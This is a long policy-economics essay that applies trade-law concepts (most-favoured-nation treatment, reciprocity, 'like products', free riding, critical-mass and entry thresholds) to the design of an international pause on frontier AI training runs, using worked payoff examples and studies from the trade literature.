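Bessent's call for "balance and reciprocity" with China uses the same terms as the 2026 trade paper, which describes a new economic order "premised on reciprocity and balance" and uses reciprocity as an argument against treating everyone alike. An American negotiator who asks for a reciprocal pause may therefore not want identical limits. China's defence of MFN is also weak evidence that it would accept an identical cap on AI, because equal tariffs help a large exporter, while a freeze would keep a country that is behind in AI from catching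 up.

### What would make two training runs "alike"

GATT's promise covers only "like" products. If steel pipes and steel sheets aren't alike, A can charge different tariffs on them, even if B makes all the pipes and C all the sheets. Horn and Mavroidis (2001) point out in *Economic and Legal Aspects of the Most Favoured Nation Clause* that how far MFN reaches depends entirely on how such terms are interpreted.

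Governments learned early that they could favour one country without naming it. In 1904 Germany reduced its duty on certain cattle that were reared at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for at least a month each year at 800 metres or higher. Swiss cattle could qualify, but the Netherlands was too flat for Dutch cattle to meet the conditions.

A GATT panel considered a less obvious distinction in 1981. Spain charged a 7% duty on some types of unroasted coffee, including the main type it bought from Brazil, and let milder types in duty-free. The panel decided that all the types were like products, despite their different tastes, because companies mostly sold them in blends and people used them all for the same drink.

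Under GATT, treatment must also be equal in practice. Canada let certain car manufacturers import vehicles duty-free under rules that didn't mention where the vehicles came from. Those manufacturers mainly imported from their own affiliates, so the benefit went mostly to a few countries. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Canada in 2000.

A pause with exemptions would need its own definition of likeness. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 operations, but its council lets a company in A use 10^25 to train a model that designs medicines. A company in B then asks to do a run of the same size. The council could compare the two runs in several ways:

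- **Size.** Inspectors can count operations fairly easily, but 10^25 operations could train either a narrow chemistry model or a general one that also writes software.
- **Purpose.** Both companies might say they want to design medicines, while one of them builds a model that can do much more.
- **Capability.** This is closest to the danger, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until developers have trained it.
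- **Safeguards.** Two otherwise identical runs present different risks if inspectors can watch one and not the other.

A workable definition would probably combine size, training data, permitted uses and safeguards. It would have to ignore the developer's nationality and any condition that stands in for it. For instance, if the council required a security feature found only in the newest American chips, Chinese developers who couldn't buy those chips would never qualify, even though the requirement would look like a safety rule.

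Safeguards make it harder to judge whether two training runs are alike than whether two traded goods are. A customs officer can compare two bags of coffee without visiting the farms, but the council would have to judge a training run before the model exists, partly by how the developer plans to conduct it. Council members could easily find a technical reason to refuse a rival. An independent panel would be more credible than a council whose members compete with one another, although someone would still have to choose the panel.

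### Spreading an exemption and spreading a restriction

Unlike a most-favoured-nation clause, which extends a benefit to other states, a pause rule would extend a burden. When A lowers its steel tariff for B, the clause gives C the same cut, and C gladly accepts it. But if A and B stop training new AI systems, they can't make C stop by extending their rule to it, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it and C may prefer to continue. Members of a pause also can't exclude outsiders from the safety it brings, as members of a trade agreement can exclude them from lower tariffs, though they could withhold other things, such as AI chips.

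So the success of MFN is weak evidence about whether countries would accept an equal cap. MFN is closer to a narrower rule that any exemption given to one party goes to all. An exemption is an advantage, so it can be extended to other parties in the same way as a tariff cut. If the council lets A exceed the cap for medical research, B and C may exceed it for similar research on the same terms.

But a tariff cut that spreads opens more markets, which is usually the purpose of a trade agreement, whereas an exemption that spreads weakens the pause. Suppose each exempt run has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident. If A, B and C each do one, the chance of at least one accident is almost 3%, compared with 1% if only A does. The council should therefore consider all three runs when it votes on A's request.

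That could make the council refuse. Governments hesitate to make a trade concession that others will get for free, which is a drawback of MFN, but the same hesitation would help in a pause, because a pause with few exemptions is safer and easier to check. Economists have used models of tariffs to study how well the clause deters special deals. If deterrence fails, though, an exemption clause makes the damage worse, because one bad exemption becomes several.

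For this reason the conditional form seems to suit a pause better. An unconditional clause would give B the right to a medical run even if B refused the inspections A accepted. Under a conditional clause, B would have to accept the same inspections to get the exemption. In trade, the conditional form led to arguments about whether a cut in a wheat tariff was worth as much as some other concession. A pause could avoid many of these arguments if its members published the conditions before anyone applied and used them for every applicant.

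The two rules would also differ in who grants the advantage. A can lower its own tariff, but it can't properly exempt itself from a pause, because the other parties have to agree. The clause would therefore have to bind whoever approves exemptions, which in MIRI's draft treaty is the fifteen-member council. If the council had approved A's medical run, the clause would require it to approve a similar run by B, no matter how many members distrusted B.

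Secrecy is a bigger problem for a pause than for a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, since importers know what tariff they pay and can often find out what competitors pay, while a government might hide a training run. Violations of a pause are also harder to undo, because a government can refund an unlawful tariff but can't make its developers forget what they learned from a forbidden run. And an MFN clause has a distinctive effect only among three or more countries, so in a pause between only the United States and China it would just mean that each side may do whatever the other may do.

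## Whether equal treatment protects an agreement from side deals

After three or more countries reach an agreement, two of them can make a *side deal* that lowers the agreement's value to the rest, possibly without breaking any promise. The best economic argument for most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment is that it discourages side deals, and that governments expecting fewer of them will concede more in the first negotiation.

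### How a later bargain spoils an earlier one

Suppose A made no MFN promise before the steel-for-wheat deal, in which A halved its 20% tariff on B's steel and B lowered its tariff on A's wheat in return. A year later, A lets C's steel in duty-free in return for another favour. A still charges B the agreed 10%, but B's steelmakers now lose customers to C, while A's farmers still sell wheat to B at the lower tariff.

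Schwartz and Sykes, in *The economics of the most favored nation clause* (1997), considered protection against this the main benefit of MFN. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A tariff cut is worth less to the country that receives it if a competitor gets a bigger one.
2. Without MFN, the government that made the cut can later give a competitor a bigger one.
3. The receiving country knows this while it is still negotiating, so it offers less in return.
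4. The other government runs the same risk with whatever it receives, so it offers less too.
5. Some deals that would have benefited both countries never happen.
6. MFN removes the danger in step 2, because A can't charge C less than it charges B.

Suppose A's cut is worth $100 million a year to B while C still pays 20%, but only $40 million if C pays nothing. If B thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the cut is worth $70 million on average, so B won't give up more than that. If A wants at least $80 million, there is no deal. With an MFN promise, B could offer up to $100 million. It might offer somewhat less, because A could still give C the same 10%, and Horn and Mavroidis point out that MFN doesn't prevent this smaller loss.

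The argument depends on governments looking ahead, as step 3 assumes. A GATT panel believed that they do. In a case about European subsidies to oilseed producers, which had undercut an earlier tariff concession, the panel wrote that governments with no right of redress "would be reluctant to make tariff concessions" (quoted in Bagwell and Staiger, 1999, *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT*). The panel was reasoning about what governments would do, not reporting cases in which they had held back.

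### Why MFN needs a second rule

*Multilateral trade negotiations, bilateral opportunism and the rules of GATT/WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005), the published version of that paper, uses a formal model to measure how much protection MFN gives against side deals. The model's trade pattern resembles the steel-and-wheat example. A buys steel from B and C and pays in wheat, while B and C don't trade with each other. Each government cares about prices at home and about its *terms of trade*, the price of its exports relative to its imports.

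The three countries start with an efficient agreement, meaning no government can gain unless another loses. A and B then look for a new deal that benefits them both while C keeps its tariff unchanged. Any such deal must therefore hurt C.

Without rules, countries A and B can always find a side deal that hurts C. The simplest is for A to raise its tariff on C's steel. If the first agreement forbids that, A and B can instead lower their tariffs on each other's goods, which worsens C's terms of trade.

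MFN stops some of these deals but not all. Suppose A lowers its steel tariff for B and, as MFN requires, for C. In return, B lowers its tariff on A's wheat. B then buys more wheat, which makes wheat more expensive for C. Even though A treats B and C alike, C can lose more from the higher wheat price than it gains from the lower steel tariff, especially if B cuts its tariff much further than A does.

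Bagwell and Staiger close this gap with *reciprocity*, which in their model means that a new deal must increase the value of each partner's imports and exports by the same amount, at existing prices. Suppose a tonne of steel buys two tonnes of wheat, and B sells 100 tonnes of steel for 200 tonnes of wheat. If B sells 10 more tonnes of steel under a reciprocal deal, it must buy 20 more tonnes of wheat. B then trades 110 tonnes of steel for 220 tonnes of wheat, so the price is still two to one.

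To prove this in general, let *E* be B's steel exports, *M* its wheat imports and *p* the price of steel in wheat. Trade balances before the deal, so *M*₀ = *p*₀*E*₀. Reciprocity requires *M*₁ − *M*₀ = *p*₀(*E*₁ − *E*₀), which gives *M*₁ = *p*₀*E*₁. Trade must also balance at the new price, so *M*₁ = *p*₁*E*₁. Therefore *p*₁ = *p*₀.

Reciprocity therefore keeps B's price unchanged, and MFN ensures that C faces the same price as B, so C is exactly as well off as before. Reciprocity alone wouldn't protect C, because without MFN the price in A's trade with C could still change.

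GATT also lets a government complain about a lawful act that took away market access it had bargained for, if it couldn't reasonably have expected the act. The United States brought such a complaint about European tariff preferences for citrus from some Mediterranean countries, and the Europeans brought one about an American semiconductor agreement with Japan. In the model, this remedy alone would stop every opportunistic deal, but Bagwell and Staiger think it is too cumbersome to be more than a backup.

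Their result applies to strict rules, but WTO members apply reciprocity loosely, and free-trade areas are exempt from MFN. C is also unusually passive in the model. Horn and Mavroidis note that a country in C's position might change its own tariff or offer A a better deal than B's.

### The Uruguay Round without MFN

Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*, modelled the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiations of 1986–94, to estimate how much harm side deals would do in practice. They began with world trade in 1990, divided into six large economies (counting the European Union as one), five regions covering the rest of the world, and 49 types of goods.

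The economists then added bargaining to the model. Seven pairs of governments negotiate at the same time over 151 tariffs on non-agricultural goods, and each pair takes the other pairs' results as given. The economists chose each government's bargaining strength so that the model's tariff changes matched the real changes between 1990 and 2000 as closely as possible. They then reran the round without MFN, so that the two governments in each pair could lower tariffs for each other alone.

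| Change in real income from 1990 | With MFN | Without MFN |
|---|---|---|
| World | +0.06% | −0.02% |
| Japan | +0.10% | +0.32% |
| European Union | +0.02% | +0.06% |
| South Korea | +0.17% | +0.15% |
| United States | +0.01% | −0.13% |
| Canada | +0.02% | −0.49% |
| Australia | +0.06% | −1.71% |

Without MFN, the world lost everything it had gained from the round and a little more, because governments cut tariffs too much. Each pair of governments tried to give its own exporters an advantage over everyone else's, and many tariffs fell below zero, so governments were subsidizing imports. With MFN, governments cut too little, partly because of free riding, and achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

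No pair would have predicted this by looking only at its own deals. Without MFN, Australia would have gained 0.08% from its two deals if each had been the only deal made, but it lost about 1.7% once all seven pairs made deals. Members of a pause could make the same mistake by approving several exemptions that each look harmless but together undo the agreement.

All these effects are small, but the finding that MFN was better for the world is fairly robust. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from 0.03% to 0.53% of world real income. It is much less certain which countries would have lost without MFN. If all the governments are equally strong bargainers, Australia gains from dropping MFN and Japan loses. The model also leaves out domestic politics, and its predicted tariff changes correlate with the real ones at only 0.38.

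The study supports only part of Schwartz and Sykes's argument. It shows that deals between pairs can badly harm other countries, but it doesn't show that governments concede less when they foresee the harm. The pairs in the model bargain simultaneously, so no country makes a concession that a later deal could spoil. For a pause, it matters more whether fear of side deals keeps countries from joining, and the evidence on that is still mostly theoretical.

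### Choi's argument about investment

Equal treatment may also affect what countries do before anyone sets the terms. Choi (1995), in *Optimal Tariffs and the Choice of Technology*, compared exporters who expect a single tariff with exporters who might face different ones. As Horn and Mavroidis describe the model, two identical firms in different countries first decide how much to invest in cutting their costs, and then the country that buys their goods sets its tariffs.

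Without a most-favored-nation (MFN) rule, the importing country would charge the more efficient firm a higher tariff. Both firms know this, so they invest less. MFN prevents the importing country from singling out either firm, so both choose technology with lower running costs. This happens even though two identical firms would have faced identical tariffs without MFN, because the possibility of different treatment was enough to discourage investment.

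The importing country gains in the long run, even though it gave up the power to discriminate between exporting countries. The exporting countries lose in most cases.

Something similar could happen in a pause. Suppose A is deciding whether to spend heavily on making its data centres easy to inspect. If the treaty's council could later impose a stricter limit on A alone, because A's compliance had become the easiest to check, A would have a reason not to spend the money. A limit that has to be the same for everyone would remove that reason. This is only an analogy with Choi's result, since his model is about production costs and tariffs.

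### Three powers and a military exemption

Suppose three rival powers, A, B and C, are considering a pause. A few years into it, A and B might agree to exempt each other's military training runs while C stayed bound by the limit.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pause | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B exempt each other | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| All three race | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Assume that A and B won't pause without C. Before joining, C considers what A and B will do later. They prefer 6 to 4, so they will make the side deal, and C will end up with −1. C gets 1 by staying out, so it stays out and everyone races. A and B then get 1 each, when they would have got 4 each if they had been unable to make the side deal.

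C may be unsure whether they will make the deal. If it puts the probability at *q*, joining is worth 4(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 4 − 5*q*. This is more than 1 as long as *q* is below 60%, so C would accept quite a large risk. But if C thought falling behind in military AI was worth −16 rather than −1, it would join only if *q* was below 15%.

Under an equal-treatment rule, any exemption for one party goes to all of them. If A and B exempt their military training, C may do the same, and the race resumes with a payoff of 1 each. A and B would rather have 4, so they don't ask for the exemption. C can join safely, because even if they did ask, C would get 1, the same as outside the pause. If the rule works, no party ever uses it. Horn and Mavroidis make a similar point about MFN, which can change the outcome of a negotiation even when no government would have discriminated without it.

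Giving C a veto over new exemptions would also stop the side deal. But C could then demand something in return for approving an exemption that hurt nobody, such as one for a small medical training run. Under the equal-exemption rule, A and B could go ahead with the run as long as C could do one too.

C could also pay A and B not to make the deal. Horn and Mavroidis observe that if governments can compensate one another freely, they may reach an efficient result without MFN. In the example, C would lose 5 from the deal and A and B would gain 4 between them, so C could offer them slightly more than 4 to drop it. That would preserve the pause but leave C with slightly less than 0, compared with 1 if it had stayed out. C would therefore join only if A and B compensated it in advance.

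### When the rule fails to protect C

The equal-exemption rule gives C no protection if A and B keep their exemption secret, since C can't claim an exemption it doesn't know about. Suppose C has a probability *d* of discovering the deal in time to resume its own training. The deal is then worth 6(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 6 − 5*d*, to A and to B. This is more than 4 when *d* is below 40%. Inspectors therefore need a fairly good chance of finding a secret exemption, though they don't need to be certain of finding it.

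Secret bargaining is less of a problem than secret exemptions. In a version of Bagwell and Staiger's model, A makes its offers to B and C privately, and the conclusions are the same because the resulting tariffs still have to follow the rules. Similarly, A and B could negotiate an exemption privately without harming C if they had to publish it before using it.

An exemption can also be open to everyone but useful only to some. Suppose A and B exempt military AI training in computing centres so large that only they have them. C gets the same legal right but can't use it, so the payoffs are still 6, 6 and −1. If C needs two years to build such a centre, A and B have a two-year head start. A similar problem arose under MFN alone, where C still lost even though A gave it the same steel tariff as B.

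In trade, reciprocity solves this problem by holding the price constant, which anyone can check. The balance between rival AI programmes has no comparable measure. A and B could offer C computing power, or access to what they learned from the exempt runs, but the three governments would probably disagree about how much was enough. C might also want a version of GATT's complaint procedure to challenge an exemption that broke no rule but destroyed the benefit it had joined for.

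The rule also doesn't deter a party that wants the race to resume. Suppose A has pulled so far ahead that it would get 5 from a race instead of 1. A now prefers a race to the pause, and an exemption that spreads to everyone would let it end the pause without violating it. If the exemption needs B's consent, B will refuse, because it would fall from 4 to 1. A can't compensate B, since A gains only 1 and B loses 3. But if A expected 8 from a race, it would gain 4 and could pay B enough to agree, which would put C back in the race it had joined the pause to avoid.

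### Johnson's objection to non-discrimination

In a 1976 passage quoted by Horn and Mavroidis, the economist Harry Johnson wrote that non-discrimination, or equal treatment, "has no basis whatsoever in the theoretical argument" for liberal trade, or in "any rational economic theory of the bargaining process".

The first half of this objection is hard to answer. If free trade is best for the world, the best tariff is zero, and equal treatment doesn't matter. It matters only when governments have a reason to charge tariffs, and the best tariffs may then be unequal. For example, a government that needs revenue does less damage if it sets the highest tariffs on suppliers whose sales will barely fall. If an industry is more efficient on a large scale, it may be better to favour one supplier over several small ones.

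The same is true of exemptions from a pause. If the world needs one dangerous medical run, the safest choice may be to let the most careful laboratory do it and refuse everyone else. An equal-exemption rule would either forbid this or allow several runs when only one is needed.

But an exemption that makes sense once a pause exists can still make the pause harder to agree on. C may accept that A has the most careful laboratory and still worry about what else A will do with an exemption that C can't have. Schwartz and Sykes were asking what makes governments willing to sign, and this worry could put C off even if the exemption is efficient.

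Since 1976, economists have developed several bargaining models in which MFN helps, which weakens the second half of Johnson's objection. After surveying this work in 2001, Horn and Mavroidis concluded, "not without trepidation", that it tends to support the clause. They added that the reasons in the models mostly differ from those policymakers give. Many policymakers assume that discrimination is bad in itself, but in the models MFN helps only in particular circumstances, and often only when combined with another rule.

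Horn and Mavroidis also ask why governments that can bind themselves to treat everyone equally in future don't simply bind themselves to the best agreement, a problem most of the models don't address. For a pause, the best agreement might ban all exemptions. A plausible answer is that negotiators can't know in advance which exemptions they will need. They can still promise that any exemption will be open to everyone, although this promise is worth little to a country that doubts it could use one.

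## Whether equal treatment makes agreement harder to reach

Equal treatment discourages side deals, but it also gives countries a reason to wait. In the steel-for-wheat example, C got A's tariff cut without giving anything in return. If B had expected C to make the deal with A, B could have kept its wheat tariff and waited for the same free cut. If B and C both wait, nobody offers A anything, and A's steel tariff stays at 20%.

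### Bargaining in pairs

*Tariffs and the Most-Favored-Nation Clause* (Caplin and Krishna, 1988) presents an early formal model of this problem. As Horn and Mavroidis describe it, four countries trade in a ring, each with its two neighbors, so A trades with B and D but not with C. Without MFN, each country negotiates a separate tariff with each partner. MFN leaves it only one tariff to negotiate, so it bargains with one partner and gives the other the same rate.

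Suppose, for illustration, that a tariff cut of size *x* is worth 4*x* to the partner that receives it and costs the country making it *x*² for each partner it applies to. Without MFN, A and B each gain 4*x* − *x*² from an equal exchange of cuts, which is highest when *x* is 2. With MFN, A's cut also applies to D, so it costs A twice as much. Each now gains 4*x* − 2*x*², which is highest when *x* is 1.

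MFN therefore halves the cuts. Each country ends up with 6, counting both its partners, compared with 8 without MFN. A and B ignore the benefit their cuts bring to C and D, and C and D likewise ignore the benefit to A and B.

Horn and Mavroidis doubt that this is free riding, since every country negotiates and none holds back in the hope that others will make concessions. They think the model shows instead that MFN makes a country give up more with each concession. They point out that the result depends on the countries bargaining in pairs. If all four in the example negotiated together, they would choose cuts of 2 and get 8 each, with or without MFN.

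### Bargaining together

Ludema (1991), in *International Trade Bargaining and the Most-Favored-Nation Clause*, modelled three countries that can negotiate together, and found that the free-rider problem disappears. One country proposes tariffs for all three, and the other two respond at the same time. If only one accepts, it can change its mind. GATT negotiators had a similar right to make their acceptance depend on what others accepted.

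Suppose each country's tariff cut costs it 3 and is worth 2 to each of the other two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A and C cut | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Nobody cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B would get 4 by refusing if A and C still went ahead. But C accepted a package that included B's cut and would lose 1 without it, so C withdraws and the three have to start again. B does better to accept, because refusing brings only a delay.

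This works only if A and C would rather start again than go ahead without B. Suppose each cut is worth 4 to each of the others instead of 2. All three then get 5 if they all cut. If B refuses, A and C still get 1 each from cutting, so they may well go ahead, in which case B gets 8. A and C could threaten to call off the deal, but B has little reason to believe them, since doing so would leave each of them 1 worse off.

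The models differ in two main assumptions. Countries bargain in pairs in Caplin and Krishna's model but can bargain as a group in Ludema's. In Ludema's model, one country's refusal also leads another to withdraw, so a country that refuses can't count on the others to go ahead.

Apart from free riding, MFN also matters in Ludema's model because, without it, the country that makes the first proposal can play the other two against each other and sometimes take nearly all the gains. Horn and Mavroidis doubt that going first would matter so much in real negotiations.

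A pause among three countries could resemble either version of the example. If all three could build dangerous systems, a pause without one of them might do little for the other two, so none could expect the others to pause while it kept building. If one country is years behind, the other two have good reason to pause without it.

### What American tariffs show

Ludema and Mayda (2009) examined the question with data in *Do countries free ride on MFN?*. They assumed that any country can stay out of a negotiation and that the rest will then make the best deal they can among themselves. This assumption rules out the threat that prevented free riding in Ludema's 1991 model.

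Under these assumptions, a country's willingness to pay for a tariff cut is roughly proportional to the square of its share of the exports, because a country with a larger share gains more from a given cut and its participation also leads to a larger cut. Suppose one exporter has 40% of the market and four others have 10% each. The large exporter's squared share is 0.16, while the small exporters' squared shares add up to 0.04. The large exporter will therefore pay about four times as much as the four small ones combined, even though they sell the same amount in total.

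Free riding should therefore be worse, and tariffs higher, for products that come from many small exporters. Ludema and Mayda tested this on American tariffs in 75 manufacturing sectors. They measured how concentrated each sector's exporters were in 1993, near the end of the Uruguay Round, by adding up the squares of their market shares. The sum is close to 0 with many small exporters and 1 with only one. They compared this measure with the sector's average tariff from 1995 to 1999, when the United States was phasing in the agreed cuts.

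Tariffs were lower where exporters were more concentrated. An increase of 0.1 in the concentration index was associated with a tariff 0.8 percentage points lower, about a fifth of the 4.2% average. Ludema and Mayda estimated that tariffs would have been about a third lower without free riding.

The pattern might have another cause, such as lobbying by large foreign exporters. To check, the researchers looked at import quotas and other non-tariff barriers, which governments often apply to some countries and not others. Lobbying should affect these barriers too, but free riding under MFN shouldn't. In data from 1983, tariffs were again lower where concentration was higher, but non-tariff barriers were not.

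I find this fairly convincing evidence that free riding raised American tariffs, though the size of the effect is less certain. There are no public records of which countries bargained over which products, so Ludema and Mayda had to infer participation from market shares. When they divided the imports into 386 sectors, the effect was about half as large. In the 1983 data, free riding explained only about 8% of the variation in tariffs.

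In principle, reciprocity could remove the free ride, because if prices stay constant, as in Bagwell and Staiger's model, an outsider gains nothing from other countries' cuts. But negotiators don't seem to have measured concessions that carefully. Ludema and Mayda cite a survey of Uruguay Round delegations in which none had tried to calculate the concessions it received.

Free riding made the tariff cuts smaller, but the round still succeeded, and in Bagwell and colleagues' simulation the world did better with the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule than without it.

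### Why large countries lost patience

In Cebi and Ludema's model, large countries turn against unconditional MFN as small countries' exports grow. The model also explains why large countries tolerate free riding at first. Two large countries want many small ones to lower their tariffs. Conditional MFN lets them shut out a small country that refuses, but unconditional MFN doesn't, so they have to offer it something extra.

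In return, the large countries get better trading partners. Guaranteed access to their markets encourages workers in small countries to move into export industries, which makes trade more valuable and weakens the domestic industries that oppose tariff cuts. At first these gains outweigh the loss of the threat to shut small countries out, because that threat has little effect on a country that exports little.

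Cebi and Ludema ran simulations with assumed values rather than estimates from trade data, and the large countries didn't always change their preference. When small countries had stronger and more varied domestic opposition to trade, their export industries stayed small and the large countries kept preferring the unconditional clause.

Members of a pause might similarly ignore an outsider with a few thousand AI chips, then regret having no way to pressure it once it has a few million.

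### Many treaties and little extra trade

Governments quickly signed dozens of MFN treaties after the Cobden–Chevalier agreement of 1860, which suggests that free riding didn't make such agreements very hard to reach. But they may have signed so readily because the treaties required little that they weren't already doing.

Accominotti and Flandreau (2006), in *Does Bilateralism Promote Trade?*, collected trade figures for about thirty countries at five dates between 1850 and 1870. They compared pairs of countries with and without a most-favoured-nation (MFN) treaty, controlling for influences such as income and distance. The treaties had no significant effect on trade.

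The timing also gives reason to doubt that the treaties increased trade. Many governments had begun lowering tariffs on their own in the 1840s. European exports grew by about 5.4% a year in the 1850s and 4.9% a year in the 1860s, when the treaties were spreading. Accominotti and Flandreau concluded that the way governments made trade policy changed more in 1860 than the policies themselves did.

The treaties may still have increased trade in particular goods, even if this didn't show up in total trade figures. They may also have made it harder to raise tariffs again. But the study is a good reason not to judge an agreement by how many governments sign it. A hundred governments could sign an AI pause without slowing AI development if none of them had a developer near the limit.

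### Bargaining among the largest

Trade negotiators limit free riding without giving up most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment by using the *principal-supplier rule*. A country negotiates its tariff on a product with the largest exporters of that product, and all other exporters get the same tariff without offering anything in return. Ludema and Mayda show that this is close to the best possible arrangement when some countries can't be persuaded to take part. Large exporters will offer the most in return for a tariff cut, and when they take part, less of the benefit goes to countries that offer nothing.

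A *critical-mass agreement* applies the same idea to a whole sector. Some countries agree to lower their tariffs for everyone, but only once the agreement covers enough of the trade that they can tolerate the remaining free riders. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which removed tariffs on products such as computers and semiconductors, needed participants with about 90% of world trade in those products to take effect. The original signatories had about 83%, and enough others joined by the following spring.

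Critical mass differs from unanimity because only a very large country can block the agreement on its own. If the agreement requires countries with 90% of the trade to join, a country with 15% can block it by staying out.

### Agreeing on one number

The economist Martin Weitzman thought a common commitment could make agreement easier by helping to overcome free riding. *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2017) compares negotiating a separate emissions limit for each country with negotiating a single minimum carbon price that applies to all countries, with each keeping the revenue it collects.

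When each country negotiates its own limit, it wants a lenient one, because a strict limit burdens the country that accepts it and mostly benefits others. Negotiating a common price gives countries a reason to want a higher one, since it makes everyone else do more too.

Suppose there are five identical states. Each gains 1 for every unit of total effort and loses *p*²/2 for its own effort, *p*. A state choosing alone maximizes its net gain from its own effort, *p* − *p*²/2, by setting *p* to 1. If all five choose 1, total effort is 5 and each state gets 5 − ½, or 4.5.

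Now suppose the states vote on one level of effort for everybody. A common level of *p* produces total effort of 5*p*, so each state gets 5*p* − *p*²/2. This is highest when *p* = 5, where each state gets 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. The states are as selfish as before, but each unit of effort a state votes for now brings four more from the others.

Weitzman also argued that one number is easier to negotiate than many. With five separate limits, negotiators have five things to argue about, and each negotiator can point to somebody else's lenient limit. He admitted that this part of his case was more a plausible conjecture about behaviour than a theorem. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* provides a little experimental support. More countries joined the resolution when the negotiators aimed for a uniform carbon price, and their contributions were more equal. But unlike real governments,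 the participants didn't have to defend the result to voters or industries at home.

The main objection is that real states want different things. Suppose the five states have the same costs but care about the problem to different degrees, and their average benefit is still 1.

| Benefit per unit of total effort | Preferred common level | Payoff if each state chooses alone | Payoff at a common level of 5 |
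|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.98 | −7.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.82 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 6.02 | 22.5 |
| 1.8 | 9 | 7.38 | 32.5 |

A majority would still vote for 5, but two of the five states would be better off with no agreement. The least concerned state would reject even its own favourite level, which gives it only 0.5, compared with 0.98 if it leaves most of the restraint to the others. If all five must consent, they cannot agree on any common level.

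The other three states could pay the two reluctant ones to consent, since at a level of 5 the three gain a total of 49.6 and the two lose only 8.8. But the negotiators would then have to agree on payments as well as a level, and a state that expects to be paid has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

Weitzman avoided this problem by assuming that countries would accept a majority vote weighted by population, which he called "truly a heroic assumption". He thought a rule requiring near-unanimity would make significant progress on climate change virtually impossible. His argument for giving every country the same commitment therefore doesn't support letting any one of them veto it.

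A cap on AI training fits his argument less well than a carbon price does. Nearly every country emits carbon, so a common price requires some effort from nearly all of them, whereas a common training cap requires nothing of a country with no developer near the limit. Most countries could vote for a very strict cap without giving anything up, and the few that would have to stop would probably ignore the vote. Members of a pause must also agree on exemptions, inspections and when to resume, not just on a single number.

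### Who could free ride on an AI pause

The computing power needed to train the most advanced models is highly concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the paper's dataset in early 2025 and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and countries have built many more data centres since, so these shares are only a rough guide to late 2026.

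On those figures, a pause between two countries would cover about 90% of the computing power, the same level of coverage that the Information Technology Agreement required. The squares of the countries' shares add up to about 0.59. In Ludema and Mayda's model of tariffs, free riding disappears when this sum exceeds about 0.42. That threshold doesn't apply directly to a pause, because an exporter's gain from a tariff cut depends on its market share, while a country with no data centres could benefit greatly from a pause. Still, it is encouraging that so few countries would have to do most of the restraining.

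Leicht's point about a major developer breaking ranks implies that neither the United States nor China could free ride for long. But each might still delay joining in the hope of better terms.

The countries most likely to free ride are those that are behind in AI but have the money, electricity and chips to catch up. France, Britain, Japan and the Gulf states might fit this description to some extent. A country two years behind could stay outside a pause for about two years before its developers passed the limit. It could also invite foreign companies to move their training runs there, which would let it catch up much faster.

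Most other countries could free ride on a pause without doing much harm, because a state with no large data centres adds almost nothing to the danger. The exceptions are places that supply the industry. Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them, so their cooperation could matter more than their own computing power suggests.

Coverage of 90% is less reassuring for a pause than for a tariff agreement. If countries with 10% of the trade stay outside a tariff agreement, they get a limited benefit at the others' expense. If countries with 10% of the computing power stay outside a pause, the danger depends on how that power is divided among them. Suppose a frontier training run needs 3% of the world's computing power. Twenty countries with 0.5% each couldn't do one unless they pooled their resources, but a single country with 10% could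 do three at once. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power a run needs, so an outsider that was harmless when the pause began might become dangerous later.

Members could pressure an outsider by withholding chips while keeping the pause in place. This threat is more believable than a threat to resume a race that no member wants, because members benefit from keeping chips from a country that is trying to catch up. Withholding chips would work less well against an outsider that already has enough or can make its own.

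## Making the pause depend on everyone joining

Withholding chips is one way to pressure a country outside the agreement. An all-or-nothing rule relies on a harsher threat, that nobody will pause if any required country stays out.

Making the pause depend on everyone joining is an extreme form of *entry threshold*, the number or list of states that must join before a treaty binds anyone. Almost all environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), though researchers know little about how well thresholds work. A threshold lets a government sign without the risk of pausing alone. It should also discourage free riding, because a state that blocks the treaty by refusing to join can't benefit from the others' restraint. But that works only if the other states would really let the treaty fail.

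### Ten states and one refusal

Suppose ten identical states are considering a pause. Each state that pauses makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including itself, but it gives up 4 by pausing. A state that pauses alone gets 1 − 4 = −3, so no state pauses alone. If all ten pause, each gets 10 − 4 = 6.

Without a threshold, a state that expects the other nine to pause gets 6 by joining them and 9 by staying out, so it stays out. If the treaty takes effect only if all ten states join, that state's refusal means nobody pauses and it gets 0 instead of 6, so it joins. Ludema's three-country tariff model worked in much the same way.

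If one state refuses anyway, the other nine can give up on the pause and get 0 each, or pause without it and get 9 − 4 = 5 each. The treaty allows them to keep building but doesn't require it, and they could sign a new treaty among themselves the following week. If the tenth state expects them to pause without it, it refuses and gets 9.

The economist Scott Barrett built a theory of treaties around this problem, beginning with *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994). There is no world government to enforce treaties, so a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that its members must prefer staying in to leaving, and any threat that keeps them in must be one the others would carry out. Game theorists had shown that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any bargain by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. Barrett objects in *International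 Cooperation and the International Commons* that this assumes governments can't renegotiate, when they often do. If they can, and there are at least three of them, there may be no treaty that can hold them all to full cooperation.

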